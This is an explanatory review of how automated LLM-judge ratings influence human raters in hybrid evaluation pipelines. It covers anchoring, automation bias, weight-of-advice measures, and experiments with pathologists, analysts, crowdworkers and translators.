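# How automated ratings affect human raters: over-reliance, anchoring and declining judgement in hybrid evaluation

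## How human and automated ratings are combined

Hybrid evaluation means judging an AI system's output with ratings from both people and another model. Researchers have long used human ratings to measure the quality of translation software and chatbots. Since about 2023, large language models, the systems behind modern chatbots, have taken on much of this work because they rate thousands of items quickly and cheaply. Evaluations usually combine the two kinds of rating. A person may correct a label that a model has filled in, read the model's rating next to the text, or check a sample of its ratings. Any of these can change the person's judgement, sometimes for the better, but they can also leave an evaluation with human ratings that add little to the model's.

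### A thousand chatbot answers

Suppose a retailer wants to know how well its chatbot serves customers. It collects 1,000 answers and hires raters, people who score, label or compare items under written instructions, to score each answer from 1 (useless) to 5 (excellent). The part of the instructions that sets out what earns each score is the rubric, which might allow no more than a 2 for any answer that misstates the refund period. The retailer also has a language model score the answers using the same rubric. A model that does the same rating task as the people is an automated rater, and much of the literature calls a language model in this role an "LLM judge". An evaluation process that uses both human and automated raters is a hybrid pipeline. Real pipelines can be far larger than this one. *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (Kumar M, Nagarajan and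 colleagues, 2026) describes a retail pipeline in which a language model scores about 50,000 chatbot records a day.

Instead of giving scores, raters may assign a label ("accurate" or "inaccurate"), pick the better of two answers (a pairwise preference), or mark the faulty words in a text. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed by hand 284 recent papers on systems that write longer texts. Yes-or-no judgements appeared in 26% of them, pairwise comparisons and Likert scales (graded steps such as "poor" to "excellent") in 22% each, and numeric scales in 21%. Translation researchers often prefer marked errors. *In the Blind* (2026) draws on the human evaluation from WMT26, a yearly machine-translation competition, where raters marked 561,481 stretches of faulty text across 102,060 items and graded each one minor or major. The form of the task affects what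 a machine can suggest. Raters may drift towards a suggested number, whereas pre-marked errors draw their attention to some words and away from the rest.

The retailer then has to combine the ratings into one score per answer, perhaps by averaging those of three raters. Ratings that an evaluation treats as correct when it scores the chatbot or the automated rater are called reference labels. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) explains that people usually supply these labels because only human judgement can settle whether an answer was good, whereas a programmer can run code to see whether it works. A machine that influences the raters therefore also influences the labels later used to score it, which can inflate benchmark scores.

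A displayed rating is an automated rating that a human rater can see before submitting their final rating. A blind rating is a human rating made without seeing any automated rating of that item.

### Where the two kinds of rating meet

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) distinguish two ways of combining human and automated ratings. In "hybridization", people and the machine rate separately and someone combines the results. In "rater assistance", a person rates with the machine's help. Pipelines in practice use at least six arrangements, some of which use both methods.

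Common annotation tools such as Label Studio, Prodigy and Doccano let a model fill in the labels first, as *CALICO* (2026) notes. In the retailer's case, a rater would open an answer, find a 4 already selected, and either change it or leave it, which takes almost no work. For *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), language models proposed tags for 257 research papers. People then checked every tag against the source text and searched each paper for concerns that the models had left out. That search matters because a pre-filled form shows only what the model found. In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026), GPT-6 Astra Pro classified 60 planning errors, and three reviewers each examined all 60 labels and unanimously confirmed them. The paper rightly presents this as confirmation rather than agreement between independent raters.

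Some pipelines show raters an automated verdict beside the item but leave the form empty, so raters see the machine's output before entering their own rating. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which collected human preferences to train other models, used language models to mark responses as correct or incorrect before annotators read them. The paper reports that this step drastically improved efficiency.

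A second look reverses the sequence. The rater commits to a blind first answer, then sees the machine's answer and may revise their own. This order can itself affect how much people change their answers. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which concerns what a text reveals about its speaker, annotators saw model output only after their initial judgement. The output revealed details that people had overlooked in batches of more than 10,000 instances, such as an Italian remark that a dish did not look vegetarian. In *SciPaths* (2026), annotators with model assistance first drafted their own account of which earlier work a scientific paper depended on. They could then ask a language model, if they wished, whether they had missed anything.

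Routing saves the most human labour. The automated rater scores all 1,000 answers, and people rate only those it scored with low confidence. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) calls this the dominant hybrid strategy. The retailer can show people the machine's score or have them rate blind. The main weakness is that people never see the answers the machine scores wrongly but with high confidence. The pipeline in *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) guards against this by sending experts a random sample as well as the doubtful cases.

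When a person and a machine rate the same item differently, a second person can adjudicate. The adjudicator sees both labels but need not know which one came from the machine. In *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026), a study of hate speech that contains checkable claims, a human judge settled conflicts between a human annotator and the majority of three model runs, and the researchers assessed the judge's preferences with the source of each label hidden. Hiding the source prevents the adjudicator from favouring or discounting a label because a machine produced it. It doesn't help when the first rater and the machine make the same mistake, because the adjudicator reviews only disagreements.

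The last arrangement uses people to validate the automated rater, and here practice varies most:

- For *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), a human annotator labelled 400 claims, out of roughly 143,616 that a judge model had assessed, without seeing the judge's labels or reasoning.
- The researchers behind *RITE* (2026), a test of how shopping agents cope with faulty tools, collected three blind annotations for each of 100 runs, locked them, and only then revealed the automatic labels. They treat the blind stage as the main evidence because the revealed explanations may have influenced the later answers.
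- For *RobustMAD* (2026), a benchmark for industrial inspection, experts saw the judge's score and explanation and said whether they agreed. They did so in 93.8% of cases.

The 93.8% figure is weaker evidence than it would be if the raters had not seen the scores, because an expert who finds a score of 4 acceptable might have given a 3 alone. The annotators in the study by Kumar M and colleagues were "blind" only in the sense that they did not know which model had done the scoring. That removes a bias for or against a particular model, but it is a weaker safeguard than hiding the score.

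Imran and Zaman (2025), in *OLAF*, also list six configurations in software-engineering research, but sort them by how much work remains for people, from a large share when a model only screens out irrelevant items to none when it labels everything. They name anchoring as a main risk of only one configuration, in which models propose labels or rationales for others to review. Sorting the configurations by what the rater sees shows that more of them carry this risk, since a person who audits low-confidence labels may also have those labels on screen.

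### How common these pipelines are, and how poorly documented

*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from four language-technology conferences. LLM judges appeared in fewer than 1% of papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025. Human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over the study period, so LLM judges are now more common. Only 16% of the 2025 papers, about a third of those that used an LLM judge, explicitly compared the judge with people. In medicine, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found 134 studies with automated raters and concluded that such raters should complement expert evaluation, not replace it.

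Readers can seldom tell how the human part of such an evaluation was done. Mei and colleagues listed 20 details that a paper should report about its human evaluation, and counted a detail as reported if the paper gave any information on it. The median paper reported seven. About half described the guidelines that raters received, 46% reported how well raters agreed with one another, 9% gave a standard error or similar statistic, and none used a power analysis, which calculates how many items a study needs. The most common number of raters was three. Half of the hand-coded papers also used LLM judges, and some used people to assess those judges. At one large conference, the share of papers in which people and LLMs rated the same qualities rose from 4% in 2023 to 30% in 2024, then fell to 12% in 2025. Papers that used people to assess LLM judges documented their human evaluations no better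 than the others did.

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), a second audit with similar findings, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers. Authors mentioned training for annotators in 18.7% of tasks and released guidelines in 34.1%. Studies that evaluated models reported less than studies that built datasets, although model evaluations often rest their central claims on annotators' ratings.

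The worst gap in the evidence on how machines influence raters is in the audits. The 37-question codebook that Mei and colleagues applied includes a question on whether people and language models assessed the same qualities, but none on whether the people could see the model's rating. It is therefore unknown how many published human ratings are blind.

### How human judgement can be crowded out

For example, one of the 1,000 answers is polite and fluent but wrong about the refund period. A careful human rater working alone would give it a 2, but the automated rater has given it a 4.

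The rater may notice the mistake and still settle on a 3, because the 4 made a 2 look harsh. This is anchoring, the pull of a rating towards a value seen beforehand. Researchers often express the size of such a movement as the weight of advice, the share of the distance from a rater's first answer to the machine's answer that the final answer covers:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (machine − first) = (3 − 2) / (4 − 2) = 0.5

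A value of 0 means the rater ignored the machine's answer, and 1 means the rater fully adopted it. The measure needs a recorded first answer, so it suits the second-look arrangement but not pre-filled labels. It is undefined when the first answer already matches the machine's.

Because the machine flagged no problem, the rater may instead submit a 4 without looking up the refund period. Automation bias means accepting a machine's output, or missing what it missed, without adequate checking. It differs from anchoring, which can shift a rater's score even when the rater weighs all the evidence. Experimenters can detect automation bias by planting an error, either a deliberately wrong automated rating or a defect that the machine leaves unmarked.

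Raters may also put less effort into every answer, good or bad. A rater who used to spend 90 seconds on an answer may spend 30 once a score is on the screen. This can go unnoticed because the ratings stay correct wherever the automated score is right. Taking more time doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since a rater can spend the full 90 seconds reading and still accept a wrong score.

Skill loss is the slowest change. After a period of working with automated ratings, a rater performs worse without them. Hiding the score prevents it from influencing the next rating, but does not restore lost skill. To tell these two effects apart, the retailer could keep a blind hold-out, a random share of answers (say 100 of the 1,000) that raters always rate without seeing the score.

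Human judgement can shrink even when the raters don't change, because the retailer buys fewer ratings. Kumar M and colleagues had people label 12,980 of more than 2 million records, well under 1%, with one label each, so nobody can calculate how often two raters would have agreed. Using fewer human labels can be sound. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) sets out a way to calculate how many human labels an evaluation still needs for a given precision when automated ratings supplement them, and would replace people entirely only for low-stakes, well-defined tasks. Automated raters don't always displace people. After adjusting for year, task and venue, Yang and colleagues found that papers with an LLM judge were 1.28 times as likely to include human evaluation as papers without one, though they didn't count how many human ratings each paper used.

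### Improving a rating and checking a machine

Deference means moving a human rating towards the machine's, whether or not this improves accuracy. It is often sensible. Jain and colleagues had people and an automated rater judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time and the machine 87.7%, so a rater who copied every machine verdict would have gained more than 12 percentage points in accuracy. Deference becomes over-reliance when, on items the machine gets wrong, it makes raters less accurate than they would be alone. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring the machine where it is right, and the same rater can show both in one session.

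Copying is no longer the better choice if the human rating exists to check the machine. At the same accuracies, the machine mislabels 123 of 1,000 answers that need a simple right-or-wrong label. If the rater's mistakes are independent of the machine's, a blind rater disagrees with about 92 of those 123 labels and with about 218 correct ones. This check is noisy, but it gives the retailer about 310 disagreements to investigate, which include most of the machine's errors. In practice it works less well, because the rater and the machine tend to get the same hard items wrong. A rater who copies produces more accurate labels but always agrees with the machine, and so finds none of its errors.

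In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) raise the same worry about human oversight of AI in general. A rater who is given too much help by an AI may always defer to it, which defeats the purpose of having a person in the loop. Showing raters an automated rating may make their own ratings better reference labels for the chatbot but spoil them as a test of the automated rater. This conflict is easy to overlook because one batch of human ratings often serves both purposes.

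Whether people should defer to a machine's ratings also depends on the task. Omar and colleagues tested whether a language model could replace one member of a human panel without lowering the panel's agreement by more than a small margin. Across 201 pairings of model and dataset, the models passed in 35.3%, and in 47.3% when each used its best prompting method. The retailer cannot learn from these figures whether a model would pass on its own chatbot's answers. To find out, it has to run the comparison itself, using ratings from people who have not seen the machine's.

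## How a displayed score pulls the human score

Suppose the retailer now scores its chatbot's answers from 0 to 100. A rater working alone would give one answer 60, but submits 70 after seeing the machine's score of 80. Psychologists have studied this kind of shift for half a century, often using numbers that gave little or no information about the right answer. A machine's score is usually informative, so the size of the shift alone doesn't show that the rater made a mistake.

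### The wheel of fortune

The classic demonstration of anchoring comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They asked people to estimate quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. For each quantity, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to reach their own estimate. The group that started from 10 gave a median estimate of 25, and the group that started from 65 gave 45. The 55-point difference in a meaningless number moved the median estimate by 20 points, or about 0.36 of a point for each point on the wheel. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

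People can also supply the anchor themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw the sequence written from 8 down to 1, and 512 among those who saw it from 1 up to 8. The right answer is 40,320. The students had apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted the result upward by too little. A rater's first impression of an answer may also act as an anchor, so a rater who hasn't seen the machine's score may still be anchored.

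*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, finds that anchoring has a large average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations, which stays large after corrections for unpublished null results. The results vary widely, and about 94% of that variation reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. Anchoring is weaker or absent when the number shown is random or measures something other than the quantity being estimated. An automated rating is not random, and it scores the same item on the same scale as the human rater, so the retailer cannot count on a weak effect.

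### Why a number pulls

The oldest explanation is insufficient adjustment. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a loop in which a person checks whether the anchor is a plausible answer, shifts it a little if it is not, and repeats this until a value seems plausible. A rater who finds any score from 50 to 70 plausible would therefore stop at 70 when adjusting down from a displayed 80, and at 50 when adjusting up from a displayed 40.

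On this account, people in a hurry should stay closer to the anchor because they have less time to move away from it. Röseler and colleagues tested this prediction in four studies with 898 people, fixing their methods in advance, and found no effect of time pressure. In the largest study, 368 people answered general-knowledge questions after seeing a high or a low number. Those with a time limit took about 4 seconds per question and the others about 10, yet the anchor shifted both groups' answers about equally. The evidence is weaker than the number of studies suggests, because two of them used unusual response formats and found no anchoring effect, which left little for time pressure to change. In another, the people with a time limit finished in half the time but did not report feeling more rushed.

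A rival explanation, which psychologists call selective accessibility, is that people selectively recall evidence that fits the anchor. A rater who considers whether a chatbot's answer deserves an 80 thinks of reasons why it might, such as its polite tone and clear layout, and then scores the answer on this one-sided evidence. FORRT's *The use of category and exemplar knowledge in the solution of anchoring tasks*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records a failed 2019 attempt to repeat one of the theory's key experiments, and Röseler and colleagues regard the theory as falsified. However, *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring Effect* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of both processes in people's eye behaviour during estimation tasks.

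Anchors might also distort the scale, so that a 60 looks harsh next to a displayed 80 even though the rater's opinion of the answer has not changed. If so, making other judgements on the same scale should weaken the distortion. The experiment in *Anchoring without scale distortion* placed several such judgements between the anchor and the final estimate, and anchoring still occurred.

Finally, people may move towards a number because they reasonably treat it as a clue. Many recent experiments, including one by Röseler and colleagues, present the anchor as another participant's answer. Someone who has no idea how fast a house cat can run has good reason to use that answer. This account fits the finding that random numbers have less influence, but it doesn't easily explain why the number from a wheel of fortune had any influence.

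Each explanation suggests a different remedy for the retailer. More time should help raters who stop adjusting too early, but not those who have looked only for an answer's merits and need a prompt to look for its faults. Raters who treat the score as a clue need to know how often the machine is right. No single explanation accounts for all the results, and more than one process may affect the same rater.

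### Measuring the pull

For the rater who moved from 60 to 70 when the machine's score was 80, the weight of advice is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5. The weight can also fall below 0 or above 1. A rater who lowered the score from 60 to 50 after seeing the 80 would have a weight of −0.5, and one who raised it from 60 to 90 would have a weight of 1.5. Researchers often set such values to 0 or 1 before averaging. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, warn that this can hide the extent of anchoring.

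The measure also requires the rater's initial answer to differ from the machine's. It therefore leaves out every item on which they agreed from the start, although the machine's agreement may have stopped the rater from reconsidering. When the gap is small, even a slight change produces a large weight. If the rater starts at 78 and the machine's score is 80, moving one point towards it counts as a weight of 0.5. On the retailer's old five-point scale, a rater who starts one point from the machine's score cannot move partway towards it.

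Rosbach and colleagues use a variant that always lies between 0 and 1. It divides the size of the rater's change by the sum of that change and the remaining distance to the machine's score. For the rater who went from 60 to 70, the result is again 10 / (10 + 10) = 0.5. But the variant ignores direction. The rater who moved away from the machine's score, from 60 to 50, gets 10 / (10 + 30) = 0.25, which looks like mild trust in the machine. A rater who began at 80, in full agreement with the machine, and then dropped to 70 also gets 0.5.

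The retailer can avoid these problems by changing the displayed score at random. For example, it could show raters a score of 70 on a random half of the items that the machine scored 80. Because the half is chosen at random, the two halves differ on average only in the displayed score. If the mean human rating is 4 points lower where raters saw 70, the pull is 4 / 10 = 0.4. Raters don't have to give an initial answer for this slope to be calculated, and it includes the items on which rater and machine would have agreed without the display. The wheel of fortune experiment was of this kind, and its slope was 0.36.

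Human and machine ratings of ordinary items would rise and fall together even if the raters never saw the machine's scores, because good answers get high scores from both. Comparing the two sets of ratings therefore can't show whether the displayed score influenced the raters.

The random shift measures the average pull across a group of ratings but cannot show the pull on a single item. It also needs a lot of data. If individual ratings vary with a standard deviation of 15 points, 100 ratings in each half would give a pull of 0.4 with a standard error of about 0.2, and 400 in each half would reduce that error to about 0.1. A shift large enough to look absurd may teach raters to distrust the machine. Ratings influenced by a false score should also not become reference labels.

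### How far a rater should move

A pull of 0.4 or 0.5 sounds like a serious loss of independence. Whether it makes ratings less accurate depends on how good the rater and the machine are. Suppose that both are right on average, that their errors are independent, and that the variances of those errors are σh² for the human and σm² for the machine. A rater who gives the machine a weight of w submits

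final = (1 − w) × human + w × machine

and the error of this combined rating has a variance of

(1 − w)² σh² + w² σm².

The variance is smallest at

w* = σh² / (σh² + σm²).

This is the reasonable weight for a rater who wants to be as accurate as possible. If human and machine are equally accurate, the weight is 0.5, which is what the rater who moved from 60 to 70 used. If the human's errors have a standard deviation of 12 points and the machine's 6, the weight is 144 / (144 + 36) = 0.8, and a rater who moves only halfway to the machine's score relies on it too little. If the accuracies are reversed, the weight is 0.2 and moving halfway is too much, so a weight of 0.5 does not by itself prove bias.

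*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) derives an equivalent rule for a person who combines a prior belief with advice, in which the weight on the advice depends on how precise the person believes it to be. A rater can therefore follow the rule exactly and still rely too much on a machine whose accuracy the seller has exaggerated. The paper also reports a forecasting game in which 69 participants made an initial forecast, received advice and then made a final forecast. When two AI systems gave advice, participants gave roughly a third of the weight to their own initial forecast. That would be about right if all three forecasts were equally good and their errors were independent.

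People often move less towards advice than they would under the formula. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research in which people moved about 30% of the way on average, which is too little if adviser and recipient are equally accurate. They also cite figures of about 45% for advice from algorithms and 54% for family doctors using an AI system to assess cancer risk.

The assumption of independent errors rarely holds in evaluation, because the rater and the machine read the same text and can fall for the same fluent mistake. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the best weight becomes

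w* = (σh² − ρσhσm) / (σh² + σm² − 2ρσhσm).

If the human's errors have a standard deviation of 12 and the machine's have one of 6, a correlation of 0.5 between them raises the best weight on the machine's score from 0.8 to 1. The rater is then most accurate when copying the machine. If the accuracies are reversed, the best weight falls from 0.2 to 0, and the rater should ignore the machine. The weight stays the same, at 0.5, only when the two are equally accurate.

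Both formulas also assume that neither rater is systematically generous or harsh. If the machine scores every answer 10 points too high, raters who move halfway toward its score will add 5 points of that error to their own scores, and averaging over more raters will not remove it. The formulas do not apply when the retailer collects human ratings to check the machine, because the right weight on the machine's score is then 0, however accurate the machine is.

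### Pathologists with an automated cell counter

Rosbach and colleagues measured the pull among 28 medical experts: 25 pathologists, two pathology residents and one other member of pathology staff. Fifteen of the 28 had more than 15 years' experience. The participants estimated what percentage of the cells in an image of stained tissue were tumour cells. Pathologists do this routinely, usually by eye because counting takes too long, and their estimates often differ widely. The estimate matters because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample has too few tumour cells.

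Everyone first judged 20 images alone. At least two weeks later, they judged the same 20 with a computer's estimate on the screen, alongside example images and markings on the cells the computer had detected. In each round, half the images came with a 10-second countdown. The estimates came from a real detection model rather than being invented. They were highly accurate on about half the images and substantially wrong on the rest.

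With the machine's help, the experts' mean error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with the countdown.

The mean weight was 0.51 on the variant that ignores direction. In a regression predicting each final estimate, the expert's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the machine's estimate had a weight of 0.44. Under time pressure, the mean weight rose from 0.48 to 0.54, and the machine's weight in the regression rose from 0.41 to 0.48.

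Differences between the tasks may explain the apparent conflict between this result and the four studies that found no effect of time pressure. Ten seconds is very little time to judge a crowded image, and the experts made larger errors when hurried, so they had good reason to rely more on the machine. As a rough check, if expert and machine were equally accurate without the countdown, and the spread of the experts' errors grew in proportion to their mean error, the reasonable weight on the machine would rise from 0.50 to about 0.56, nearly the same increase as the one observed. The experts may therefore have been responding sensibly to their own uncertainty.

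More experienced experts relied on the machine less. Each step up through four bands of experience lowered the weight by 0.06, a difference of 0.18 between people with under 5 years and those with over 15, though only two participants were in the lowest band. Reliance was slightly lower when experts were more confident in their unaided estimate (0.03 per point on a five-point scale) and higher when they were more confident in their aided estimate (0.08 per point). Rosbach and colleagues suggest that reassurance from the machine may lead people to follow it. Adopting the machine's estimate could also raise confidence, because the expert's answer then matches the one on the screen.

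Some of the movement towards the machine's score was harmful. The researchers used 25% tumour cells as the dividing line because one kind of DNA sequencing requires at least that share. In 38 of 560 cases (7%), an expert was on the correct side when working alone but followed the machine to the wrong side. In 29 cases, the machine's advice corrected an expert's mistake. By this measure, the advice introduced more mistakes than it corrected, even though the average error fell. The harmful reversals were equally common with and without the countdown, but the final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 28 points under time pressure and 19 without it. The 7% also understates the risk in the cases that matter most, where the expert is initially right and the machine is wrong, because it is a share of all aided judgements, including the many in which the machine was right or the expert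 was wrong from the start.

The best evidence on over-reliance comes from splitting the cases by the quality of the advice. The machine's advice had a weight of 0.74 in the regression when it was closer to the truth than the expert had been, and 0.30 when it was further away. The experts could therefore partly tell good advice from bad, but bad advice still seemed to influence them.

These weights are probably too high, because the experiment had no group that judged the images twice without help. People seldom give the same estimate two weeks apart, and the variant that ignores direction counts any change as reliance. The regression accounts for direction, but an expert's first estimate contains some chance error, so the machine's estimate can help predict the expert's second estimate even if the expert never looked at it. The study gives good reason to believe that the machine influenced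 the experts, but its design doesn't allow a precise estimate of how much.

### Policy experts and school plans

When raters assign labels rather than numbers, researchers usually measure the pull as a rise in agreement with the machine. *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of this kind with a large language model. Four policy experts labelled the paragraphs of interview transcripts about AI policy in India, using a list of 20 topics. Each expert worked on one transcript alone and on another in which a version of GPT-4, since overtaken by far stronger models, had already marked topics. Agreement between the experts and the model, measured by Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance, averaged 43.9% when the experts worked alone and 71.5% when they saw the model's labels. The experts also worked more than twice as fast with the labels.

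Agreement rose for all four experts, from 59.6% to 62.2% for one and from 29.0% to 84.4% for another, who was interrupted throughout. Without that expert, average agreement would rise from about 49% to about 67%. Choi and colleagues report an extremely small p-value for the difference, but their test treats the paragraphs as separate observations even though only four people produced all the labels. The rise shows that the model influenced the experts, but not that their labels got worse, because the study had no independent set of correct labels and an expert may accept a suggested topic because it fits.

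An earlier stage of the study, in which the experts drew up the list of topics for labelling, offers a better hint of harm. The pair who saw the model's 22 suggestions settled on 12 topics, mostly merging or deleting suggestions rather than adding their own. The pair who worked without them produced 27. The final list of 20 included five topics that the model had missed, among them policing and surveillance, which the experts insisted on keeping. With only two people in each pair, personal style could explain some of the gap. Still, a rater who edits a list is less likely to notice what is missing than one who writes a list from scratch.

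An obvious remedy is to warn people. *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research* (Akter, Hunter and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by two of the same researchers and new colleagues, tested this. Six analysts labelled 23 school improvement plans, in which head teachers set out their goals for the year. They labelled some plans alone, some with a language model's suggestions, and some with suggestions plus a prominent warning. The warning explained anchoring bias, mentioned that earlier studies had found it in people who saw such suggestions, and asked the analysts to be "extra critical".

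The analysts' labels matched the model's 54.6% of the time when they worked alone, 73.4% with suggestions and 71.4% with suggestions and the warning. The warning removed about 2 of the 19 percentage points that the suggestions had added. The analysts also agreed more with one another when they saw suggestions. Kappa was 0.57 when they worked alone, 0.71 with suggestions and 0.69 with suggestions and the warning. An evaluator who did not know about the suggestions could take that rise as a sign of better labelling.

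Analysts worked fastest when warned, at about 90 words a minute compared with 71 with suggestions alone, which makes extra scrutiny seem unlikely. However, everyone did the plans with the warning last, so the speed may reflect practice more than the warning. They had also already got used to working with suggestions by the time they were warned.

Akter and colleagues found no significant change in how often the analysts assigned any of the 13 topics, and concluded that the analysts were not relying on the model much more than they should. This is weak evidence, because the model's suggestions could have changed which passages got a topic without changing its total, and a sample of 12 plans could easily miss moderate changes in the totals.

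Other methods may still reduce anchoring, even though this warning failed. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* finds smaller effects where experimenters used methods to counter the bias. *50 Years of Anchoring*, a preprint of the same meta-analysis, adds an experiment with 1,968 people in which such methods helped but payment for accuracy did not. A general warning may give raters too little to act on, because it doesn't identify which suggestions will mislead them. An analyst who finds a suggested label reasonable has no cause to change it.

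## How raters accept the machine's mistakes

Automation bias takes two forms when a suggestion looks reasonable but is wrong. In an error of commission, the rater follows a wrong output, for example by agreeing when the machine labels a rude answer polite. In an error of omission, the rater misses a problem that the machine did not flag. For example, if the machine underlines a misspelt product name, the rater may confirm that mark but overlook a wrong refund period two lines below.

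### Undercorrection and overcorrection

Suppose the retailer's machine labels every chatbot answer "accurate" or "inaccurate", and a rater accepts or rejects each label. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Machine's label is right | Machine's label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rater accepts it | Correct | Undercorrection |
| Rater rejects it | Overcorrection | Correct |

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, turn the two mistakes into rates:

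undercorrection = wrong labels accepted / all wrong labels

overcorrection = right labels rejected / all right labels

Overall accuracy depends on both rates and on p, the share of labels that the machine gets right:

accuracy = p × (1 − overcorrection) + (1 − p) × (1 − undercorrection)

A rater who accepts every machine label without reading it has an undercorrection rate of 100%, but is still 95% accurate if 95% of those labels are correct. A retailer that tracks only accuracy would consider this rater excellent.

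People also miss errors when they work alone, so a high undercorrection rate does not prove over-reliance. Some of the best-known experiments have no blind ratings for comparison.

### Crowdworkers and emissions tables

Beck, Eckman and colleagues ran one of the largest experiments, with 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States. They checked figures for greenhouse-gas emissions against ten tables from company reports. Each screen showed a claim such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and the participant marked it correct or incorrect. (Scope 3 covers a company's indirect emissions, except those from the electricity it buys.) The researchers had written the claims by hand, imitating errors that language models had made on similar tables.

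Everyone saw the same ten tables, but the researchers varied three features of the task at random, which gave eight conditions:

- The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong.
- Participants who rejected a figure either had to type in the right one or could simply move on.
- Half the participants could win a bonus of £0.75, on top of their £1.95 pay, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

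Only the last seven tables counted towards the results. Four of those suggestions were wrong and three were right.

Participants caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or scope, which they could check by finding the right cell. They caught only 31% of errors when they had to understand the rules for what counted as a valid figure. The retailer's raters might likewise notice a mistyped price far more often than a misapplied refund policy.

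The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so we cannot tell whether the suggestions caused the 31%. Someone who had not grasped the rules would probably have misread those tables alone too. Another result supports the explanation that participants misunderstood the rules. For one table, the suggestion was right, but only a person who knew two ways of counting electricity emissions could tell. Just 21% of participants handled that table correctly, and the others rejected the correct figure rather than deferring to the machine.

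Having to type in the correct figure made participants reject fewer suggestions. The paper's abstract describes this as reduced engagement and a greater tendency to accept errors. The results are less discouraging, because participants also rejected fewer correct figures. Accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and a regression that adjusted for age, attitudes to AI, time spent and other factors found no difference. The extra work apparently made people reluctant to reject any suggestion, right or wrong. That can still harm a retailer that relies on raters to find the machine's errors. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another supply the corrections, so that rejecting a suggestion takes no more effort than accepting it.

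The first three suggestions made no clear difference to how participants treated the rest, and neither did the bonus. Participants may already have been trying their best, or a small prize for one person in ten may have been too weak an incentive. On average, they spent about 55 seconds on a table whether the suggestion was right or wrong.

Attitudes towards AI and automation mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about them. Those with more favourable views missed more wrong suggestions. Sceptics rejected more suggestions, including some that were right, but were still more accurate overall. These patterns held after the researchers adjusted for the other factors. However, the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so another trait that sceptics share may explain the difference.

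The mix of suggestions also favoured sceptics. A participant who rejected all seven suggestions would have been right on four (57%), while one who accepted them all would have been right on three (43%). If the machine were right 95% of the time, habitually rejecting its answers could easily lower accuracy. Sceptics may therefore still miss fewer errors in ordinary pipelines, but they may not be more accurate overall.

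### Translators and unmarked nonsense

Translation researchers have tested what happens when the machine leaves an error unmarked. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method in which raters mark the faulty stretches of a translation as minor or major, then score the whole from 0 to 100. In a companion study, *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024), a GPT-4 system marked likely errors first but did not suggest a score. Raters could remove, change or add marks before giving their own score. The 21 raters were professional translators assessing English-to-German translations from the 2023 WMT competition.

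The researchers damaged some translations by replacing part of the text with nonsense. One read "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never". The machine had not marked the nonsense, so a rater who looked only at marked words would miss it. Each rater also saw the undamaged version elsewhere in the batch. The comparison group had rated blind in the earlier study.

| | Blind | With machine's marks |
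|---|---|---|
| Raters marked the damaged passage | 56% | 71% |
| Raters scored the damaged version below the original | 86% | 76% |
| Mean score of the original | 79.5 | 75.8 |
| Mean score of the damaged version | 52.6 | 52.6 |

Zouhar and colleagues concluded that automation bias was low, partly because raters passed 69% of these checks with assistance and 65% without it. Those figures match the averages of three measures: the two percentages in the table and a comparison of how many errors raters marked. The averages hide a conflict between measures, because raters with assistance marked the nonsense more often but their scores separated damaged from undamaged text less reliably. Both groups gave the damaged versions the same mean score, but raters with assistance scored the originals lower. The machine's marks may therefore have made raters judge the originals more harshly, rather than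 miss the damage.

Differences between the raters could also explain these results. The blind raters were eight bilingual speakers, while those who saw the machine's marks were professional translators. In the earlier study, ten raters with experience of a more detailed marking method also worked blind, and they marked 76% of the damaged passages. The 20-point gap between the two blind groups is larger than the 15-point gain that assistance seemed to bring. Rater differences could also account for the drop in the scores from 86% to 76%, since the experienced blind raters reached only 78% on the equivalent measure.

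Nonsense about squirrels is also easy to spot, so it tests only whether a rater is reading the text. A fluent mistranslation is harder to catch, and the crowdworkers' results for digit errors and rule errors suggest how much harder it can be.

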